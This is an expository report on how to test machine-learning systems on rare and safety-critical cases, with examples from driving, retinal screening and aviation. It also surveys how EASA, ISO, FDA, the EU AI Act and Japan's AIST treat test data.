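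The type of hazard made little difference. Impromptu VLA's clearance score was between 17.9 and 20.3 percent in all six families. A plausible explanation is that planners often don't respond to the inserted object at all, since Luo and colleagues describe paths that stay close to the original and run into the hazard.

These figures are not crash rates, because the test judges a single planned path, whereas a moving car replans many times as it approaches a hazard. The mix of hazards depends on which scenes could be edited convincingly, so the averages don't estimate performance on any real road. It would also help to know how many of the original plans, made without the hazard, cross the same region. If about 80 percent of them did too, ST-P3 would hardly be reacting to the hazards. Luo and colleagues use the original plans only to measure how far each path moved.

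### Eye disease by severity

In medicine, a large routine service can sometimes supply enough rare cases without a special collection. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems meant to find patients who need referral, using images from 201,438 visits to a London screening programme for diabetic eye disease. They based the sample size on the rarest and most serious grade, proliferative retinopathy, because they wanted similarly precise results for that grade in each of the three main ethnic groups. This required about 200,000 consecutive visits, which was feasible because the programme's staff had already graded the images.

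The table shows four of the systems. The first four columns of figures are the share of patients found.

| System | All needing referral (24,479) | Mild retinopathy with disease of the central retina (18,620) | Moderate to severe (3,881) | Proliferative (1,978) | False alarms, no visible disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
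| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

Milder cases make up 76 percent of referrals, so they largely determine the overall figure, which in this example understates how well the systems detect serious disease. The English programme requires human graders to find more than 85 percent of patients who need referral, and has no separate standard for proliferative disease. OphtAI would meet the 85 percent requirement and Retmarker would not, although Retmarker found more of the patients with the most serious disease.

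Results by patient group also need to be separated by severity, because a table by ethnicity alone would not distinguish between missing mild disease and missing disease that urgently threatens sight. Among patients who needed referral, MONA detected 90 percent of those under 30 but only 76 percent of those aged 75 or over. Another system, DRISTi, detected 91 percent of White patients and 84 percent of Black patients. According to Rudnicka et al., such differences came mainly from the milder cases. For the two more serious grades, each system's results typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, with somewhat larger gaps for older patients.

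### Where pass marks come from

Few published pass marks come with a derivation. SMIRK's developers took their thresholds from earlier work and chose by team discussion how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The 85 percent rule in eye screening was written for people rather than classifiers.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software (2018)* argues that higher-risk inputs should be better represented in the data so that their error rate is lower. To turn that principle into a number, a developer can give each slice a budget $B_h$ for the harm it may contribute, which limits its error rate to

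$$e_h \le \frac{B_h}{W_h s_h}.$$

Suppose that, in the opening example, corner cases must cause no more total harm than ordinary images. The error rate on corner cases then has to fall from 40 percent to about 0.5 percent, and confirming this takes about 600 independent cases without an error. If corner cases turn out to be ten times rarer, the limit is about 5 percent and about 60 cases are enough. The limit therefore depends on the estimates of frequency and severity, and either can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still worth doing because a reviewer can dispute its inputs, which is harder with a round number the team has inherited.

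### How a corner-case set wears out

If developers look at the corner cases a classifier got wrong, collect similar images and retrain it, a better score on the same set may only mean that they fixed those particular cases.

Choosing between versions by their scores causes a milder form of this problem, even if the developer never looks at the images, and the effect is largest on small sets. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent. If their true accuracy on corner cases is 60 percent, the best score on a set of 100 will be about 69 percent on average. On the 9,900 ordinary images, the same procedure raises the best score by only about 0.13 percentage points.

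Evidence from large public benchmarks is more reassuring about the reuse of test sets. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet set, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because years of reuse had led to overfitting.

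That may not carry over to a test that reports many slices. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied tests that score models on several criteria and let users weight them as they like. A new model changes the feedback on a single-criterion test only if it beats the best score so far, but with several criteria it can also do so by being the best under some weighting, so each submission can reveal a little more about the hidden test data. In the worst case, the test size needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ submitted models, compared with $\log k$ for a single criterion.

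Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When they received feedback on each task separately, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95 percent of trials, compared with 49 percent when they received feedback only on the overall score. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

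One defence is to restrict what developers learn about the test data. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers never received the certification images and handed the model to a separate team for testing. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes releasing only a pass or fail after each test and allowing for every possible sequence of results. Ten results can form at most 1,024 sequences. If the tester divides a 5 percent chance of error equally among them, a test that allows no misses needs about 3.3 times as many cases as it would if it were run only once. Collecting that many photographs is feasible for ordinary traffic but difficult for a condition with only 60 known examples.

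A public test procedure can also become less informative over time, because carmakers know what the test dummy looks like. Kidd and Spivey of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) varied a dummy's clothing and the street lighting in 167 night-time trials with three cars. The Subaru hit the dummy in 2 percent of its trials, the Honda in 84 percent and the Mazda in 88 percent. When the dummy wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down at all. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their systems narrowly. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president said that some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

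Tests by the motoring organisation AAA had similarly mixed results. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that night-time collision avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, but that high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. Varying the clothing between rounds of tests would make it harder to design systems around a single dummy.

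### When a fix makes other cases worse

SMIRK's monitor shows that fixing a rare problem can cause other errors. Within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The slice results show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. The monitor had learned what was normal from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and presumably the worker looked too different from them.

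In 25 simulated pedestrian encounters, four of them with the worker, SMIRK still braked every time and avoided a collision in 23, so the extra misses may not matter for the whole system. But the overall share of pedestrians found fell by only 1.4 points, which doesn't show that nearly all the extra misses involved one kind of pedestrian. Kowol and colleagues' corner-case training likewise lowered performance on ordinary scenes by 2 points. Developers should rerun both test sets after every fix and decide beforehand how much ordinary performance they are willing to lose.

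### Why not use one risk-weighted score?

A developer with separate results for twenty slices still has to choose one model to release. The obvious alternative to separate results is to calculate each model's expected harm, the sum over all slices of frequency times severity times error rate, and release the model with the lowest value. This makes the trade-offs explicit and prevents a developer from advertising only the slices where its model does well. It also avoids rejecting a model that narrowly fails one slice but would cause less harm overall. Allouah and Duchi's result also supports this method, since a test set that reveals only one score can be reused more times before its results become unreliable.

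The weakness of a single score is that it depends on the weight given to each case, meaning its frequency times its severity. Suppose model A misses 10 percent of children stepping out from behind parked cars and 2 percent of pedestrians in fog, while model B has the opposite rates. If everything else is equal, B is safer when the hidden children carry more weight, and A is safer when the pedestrians in fog do. If nobody knows those frequencies to within a factor of ten, the ranking depends on a guess. Allouah and Duchi themselves note that different weightings produce different rankings.

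A single number can also look much more precise than it is. The expected harm of 4,050 units in the opening example has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 960, nearly all of it due to the 100 corner cases. A total also doesn't show who is harmed, and two models with the same expected harm are not equally acceptable if one concentrates its misses on road workers.

Developers can require a model to pass every critical slice, then use expected harm to choose among the models that pass. They can repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of weights. If the ranking changes, they need better data on how often the conditions occur before they can say which model is safer. To reduce the risk of tuning models to the test data, they can use only pass-or-fail results during development and view the full results for each slice, from a sealed test set, only when a model is ready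 for release.

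## What do regulators and standards require?

A developer who wants a model to pass every critical slice has to decide which slices are critical, how many cases each needs and what error rate is acceptable. Regulators and standards bodies leave most of these decisions to the developer. Their texts mainly describe what kinds of evidence to produce, and many were not legally binding in December 2026.

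### EASA's data objectives

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on data. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It describes the contents as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. Four of them are central to the dataset:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write data quality requirements, including origin, labelling, accuracy, traceability, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets |
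| DM-07 | Check the data against those requirements throughout data management |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the operational design domain (ODD) and the datasets were appropriate, and that the test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Confirm that testing of the trained model is complete, including its performance over all pairs of ODD parameters |

EASA also lists methods it expects to accept, including grid counts for completeness and the chi-squared test for representativeness. It warns that checking only parameters such as altitude may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also describes a function that takes a whole dataset and returns the probability that the data came from the right distribution. The applicant checks the function on datasets from inside and outside that distribution, and these datasets don't need labels. EASA wants applicants to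 decide how they will select and verify a method before they use it, so that they can't keep trying methods until their data passes.

Stefani and colleagues read LM-16 as requiring pairwise combinatorial coverage, but the amount of data this takes depends on how finely the applicant divides each parameter. The landing cone has six parameters, which form 15 pairs. If the applicant splits each parameter into two ranges, there are 60 pairwise combinations, and six well-chosen images give full coverage. With ten ranges each, there are 1,500 combinations, and full coverage takes at least 100 images.

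The independence condition is also open to interpretation. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two sets. Two video frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are different data points, so a literal reading would allow the leakage that splitting by place prevents. The applicant has to rule out this leakage in the data quality requirements. EASA also says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. In LARD's test set, by contrast, nearly all the images are synthetic.

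If an applicant wants to use an approved model at a new airport, EASA expects a review of the ODD, new data for whatever differs, and new tests of the model. The data quality requirements stay the same.

### How EASA separates ordinary and rare conditions

EASA asks applicants to measure the model's performance on the test set (objective LM-09). They should also check its stability, meaning how it responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise, for nominal inputs and for edge and corner cases (LM-12). LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, out-of-domain inputs, and inputs designed to fool the model.

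The applicant therefore tests rare conditions separately, but these objectives don't explicitly require a separate miss rate for corner cases. The applicant also sets the acceptable level for each metric. An applicant could report one overall score and a set of robustness tests without showing a reviewer how often the detector misses a runway in a particular rare condition.

EASA does explicitly ask for a number in objective LM-04, which concerns generalisation bounds. These are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do in operation than in development. One bound in the concept paper is

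$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates, $n$ the number of training examples, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $d$ a measure of how flexible the model is. For a network with $d$ equal to one million and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 23 percentage points, which is useless for a safety argument. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests getting bounds from a large test set instead, which leads back to the arithmetic of counting misses in independent trials.

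### What the MLEAP study found

EASA commissioned a two-year study to find practical ways to meet these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and finished in May 2024. They worked on three applications:

| Application | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribe controllers' instructions despite noise and accents | 10% word error rate |
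| Visual inspection | Find dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | Reproduce the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones | Match the tables completely |

In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect a dataset's completeness and representativeness. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors. Most were not designed to measure either property, so their results needed careful expert analysis. The methods gave useful results on tables and images, but not on numerical representations of speech. The researchers concluded that no single method or tool is enough.

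They also describe a necessary trade-off between representativeness and coverage, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them. Separate test sets avoid most of this conflict in testing, but not in training.

For corner cases, they recommend specifying data in advance from the operational design domain (ODD), then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. They consider statistical testing suitable for exploring corner cases, and field trials suitable only for very specific catastrophic scenarios. Mathematical proofs can supplement statistical tests but mostly hold only near particular inputs. Over-sampling rare cases doesn't guarantee a better model. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, two methods for handling unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation.

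Belkacem and colleagues also ask what a target of 95 percent accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. If lightning damage made up 5 percent of all damage, an inspection system could find 95 percent of damage and miss all the lightning damage.

### From guidance to aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning the guidance into rules by publishing NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to define an operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also need traceable data and independent datasets. Models would not be allowed to keep learning in operation, and EASA would initially limit how critical an AI system could be.

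A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one. The consolidation phase, which includes the rulemaking, runs to 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia.

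Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for an individual project based on the concept paper. An objective that is otherwise only guidance can then become a condition for approving that project's product. But EASA initially excludes machine learning from items at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B.

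The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications towards general rules. Its first notable case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it because a bad recommendation poses little risk, and described the network's operational design domain, training data and test results to the FAA. The two then agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for that function. This approach produces a usable answer quickly, but the same evidence may not be enough for a runway detector.

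A joint committee of the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is also writing a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Cappi and colleagues used a draft of it for their landing dataset. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA treats the standard as work in progress and expects to refine its own methods as it develops. Like any industry standard, it would not become binding on publication and would gain regulatory weight only when an authority accepted it as a way to comply.

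### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers use ISO 21448 for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers test the known hazardous scenarios one by one and reduce their risk by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation, and add each one they find to the known set. At the end, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

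This division differs from the one between ordinary conditions and corner cases. A child stepping out from behind a parked car is rare but known, and a common situation can contain a hazard nobody has noticed. Waymo's engineers surely knew about stopped school buses before 2025, but by the company's account they didn't know that a software release would make a waiting car classify itself as blocking the bus. A list of corner cases can only test known hazards, while random samples of ordinary driving can also reveal unknown ones that aren't too rare to appear.

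ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. As part of its dataset lifecycle, developers analyze how flaws in the data could lead to dangerous outputs, then write requirements to prevent them. For example, if late detection of cyclists at dusk could cause a collision, the analysis should lead to a requirement that the dataset include cyclists at dusk at the relevant distances. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and neither sets a general minimum number of images.

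### Test data for medical devices

Some binding US rules on medical AI set detailed requirements for test data. The federal regulation for software that flags urgent scans, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires enough test cases from important cohorts to estimate the device's performance in each one, with confidence intervals. A cohort can be defined by an associated disease, a confounding factor or how the image was taken.

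This is close to a legal requirement to report results by slice. A chest drain is an obvious confounder for a model that flags collapsed lungs, so a strict reviewer could use this rule to demand separate results for patients without drains. But the regulation doesn't list every cohort or limit the width of confidence intervals. If a device finds 19 of 20 cases in a cohort, its measured sensitivity is 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 75 to nearly 100 percent. The reviewer decides whether 20 cases are enough.

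The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices in general. The agency asks developers to describe where the test data came from, how they kept those data independent of the development data, and how well the test patients represent the intended patients. It also asks for results by subgroup, such as sex, age, race, ethnicity or disease severity. The agency's guidance is not binding even when final, but a developer who doesn't follow it needs another convincing way to show that the device is safe and effective.

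Older guidance on computer-aided detection deals with difficult cases more directly. It allows developers to enrich a clinical study with patients who have the disease, and to run a "stress test" with cases that are hard for doctors to read but still within the intended use. The proportion of such cases differs from ordinary practice, and any interpretation of the results has to account for that difference.

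### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine possible biases, identify gaps in the data and account for the setting where people will use the system. The Article doesn't require separate tests of ordinary and rare conditions.

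It also doesn't apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed so far. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, trains and aircraft. The amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page keeps this arrangement. Sector rules apply the data requirements to those products instead, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

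Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 10 will apply directly to those that count as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025):

| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components for managing road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
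| Regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 10 does not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026 on either timetable. The postponement matters more for Annex III uses because their original date has passed, so their providers should check the amended Act before assuming they have until late 2027.

### Japan's separate checks for coverage and uniformity

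Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) publishes a voluntary guideline on machine-learning quality that treats coverage and uniformity as separate properties of a dataset. Coverage (B-1) means that each identified case has enough data. Uniformity (B-2) means that the mix of cases follows the mix in actual use. These correspond closely to completeness and representativeness, respectively.

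AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) applies both checks to four invented systems, including an object detector for autonomous driving. Before checking the data, developers examine whether they have analysed the problem well enough and distinguished the right cases. This order makes sense because a coverage score is of little use if the list of cases is poor.

According to the underlying guideline, coverage and uniformity can conflict. Coverage of dangerous cases matters more when the main aim is to avoid harm, and uniformity matters more when the aim is good average performance. Giving them separate headings makes it harder to present one as proof of the other.

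### Assembling a safety case

Test scores and data records don't explain by themselves why a system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS, is a method from the University of York for building one for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the safety requirements it inherits.
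2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance.
3. Write data requirements, justify them, and collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data kept out of development.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

At each stage, the developer produces documents and an argument for why they are good enough. A reviewer can then trace a claim such as "the system brakes for pedestrians" down to particular images and check at each step whether the evidence supports it. The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

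SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, has a complete published safety case built with AMLAS. The safety case requires the data to include a "sufficient range" of environmental conditions, pedestrians and distances within the ODD. The verification set is balanced between three human figures, one of them a construction worker, so it isn't representative of ordinary roads, where fewer than a third of pedestrians are construction workers. The balance gave the testers enough images of the construction worker to notice the monitor's problem with that figure.

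The safety case also shows that a complete argument can still leave a question open. SMIRK had many misses at the edge of the image, but they didn't contradict the safety claim because no limit applied to that slice. Outside readers can notice the problem only because the team published the slice results.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that providers covered by the AI Act build a safety case and update it when they retrain a model, change how they process data or face new operating conditions. They would decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. Otherwise, a team under time pressure could classify each retraining as minor.

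### How much data is "sufficient"?

Few of these texts give a number for the amount of data:

| Text | How much data | Rare conditions | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | The "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness | Separate tests, with limits set by the applicant | No, except where a project's special conditions apply it |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Enough to support the safety argument | Separate analysis of known and unknown hazards | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
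| US regulation for scan-flagging software | Enough to characterise each important cohort | Results by cohort | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 10 | "Sufficiently representative" | No separate test | Not yet for medical devices |
| AIST's guideline | Depends on the system and its risk | Separate check of coverage | No |

Developers can reasonably complain that this is hard to plan for. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) similarly criticizes EASA for specifying properties that an ODD must have without giving developers a format or method for writing one. Leaving the details open also creates a conflict of interest, because the company that wants approval proposes both the test and the pass mark. Two companies with equally good detectors could face very different standards, depending on how strict the requirements in their own documents are and how experienced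 their reviewers are.

EASA leaves the amount of data open because assessing completeness requires reliable information about how often events occur in the operational design domain, which applicants often don't have. It therefore expects case-by-case assessment using several methods and expert judgement. Its 2026 conference paper adds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A single number for all of aviation would be too strict for an altitude recommendation or too lenient for a runway detector.

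This is a good argument against requiring a universal number of images or a universal coverage percentage. Six images can cover every pair in a coarse division of the landing cone, so an applicant could easily satisfy such a rule without learning much about the detector. It is a weaker argument against numerical limits on error rates. The English eye-screening programme sets such a limit for its graders, and it can do so because the task is narrow and the programme sees many patients.

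A regulator could let the applicant set the maximum error rates and confidence level but require the applicant to show how they were derived. The applicant would name the critical conditions, take a maximum error rate for each from the safety assessment, and fix the confidence level before testing. This would be a modest extension of EASA's approach, which already wants test performance fed back into the safety assessment. The error rate and confidence level determine how many independent cases each test needs. An applicant who couldn't collect enough cases would have to restrict the ODD, rely on another safeguard, or argue for a less demanding requirement, and the regulator could see which option the applicant chose.
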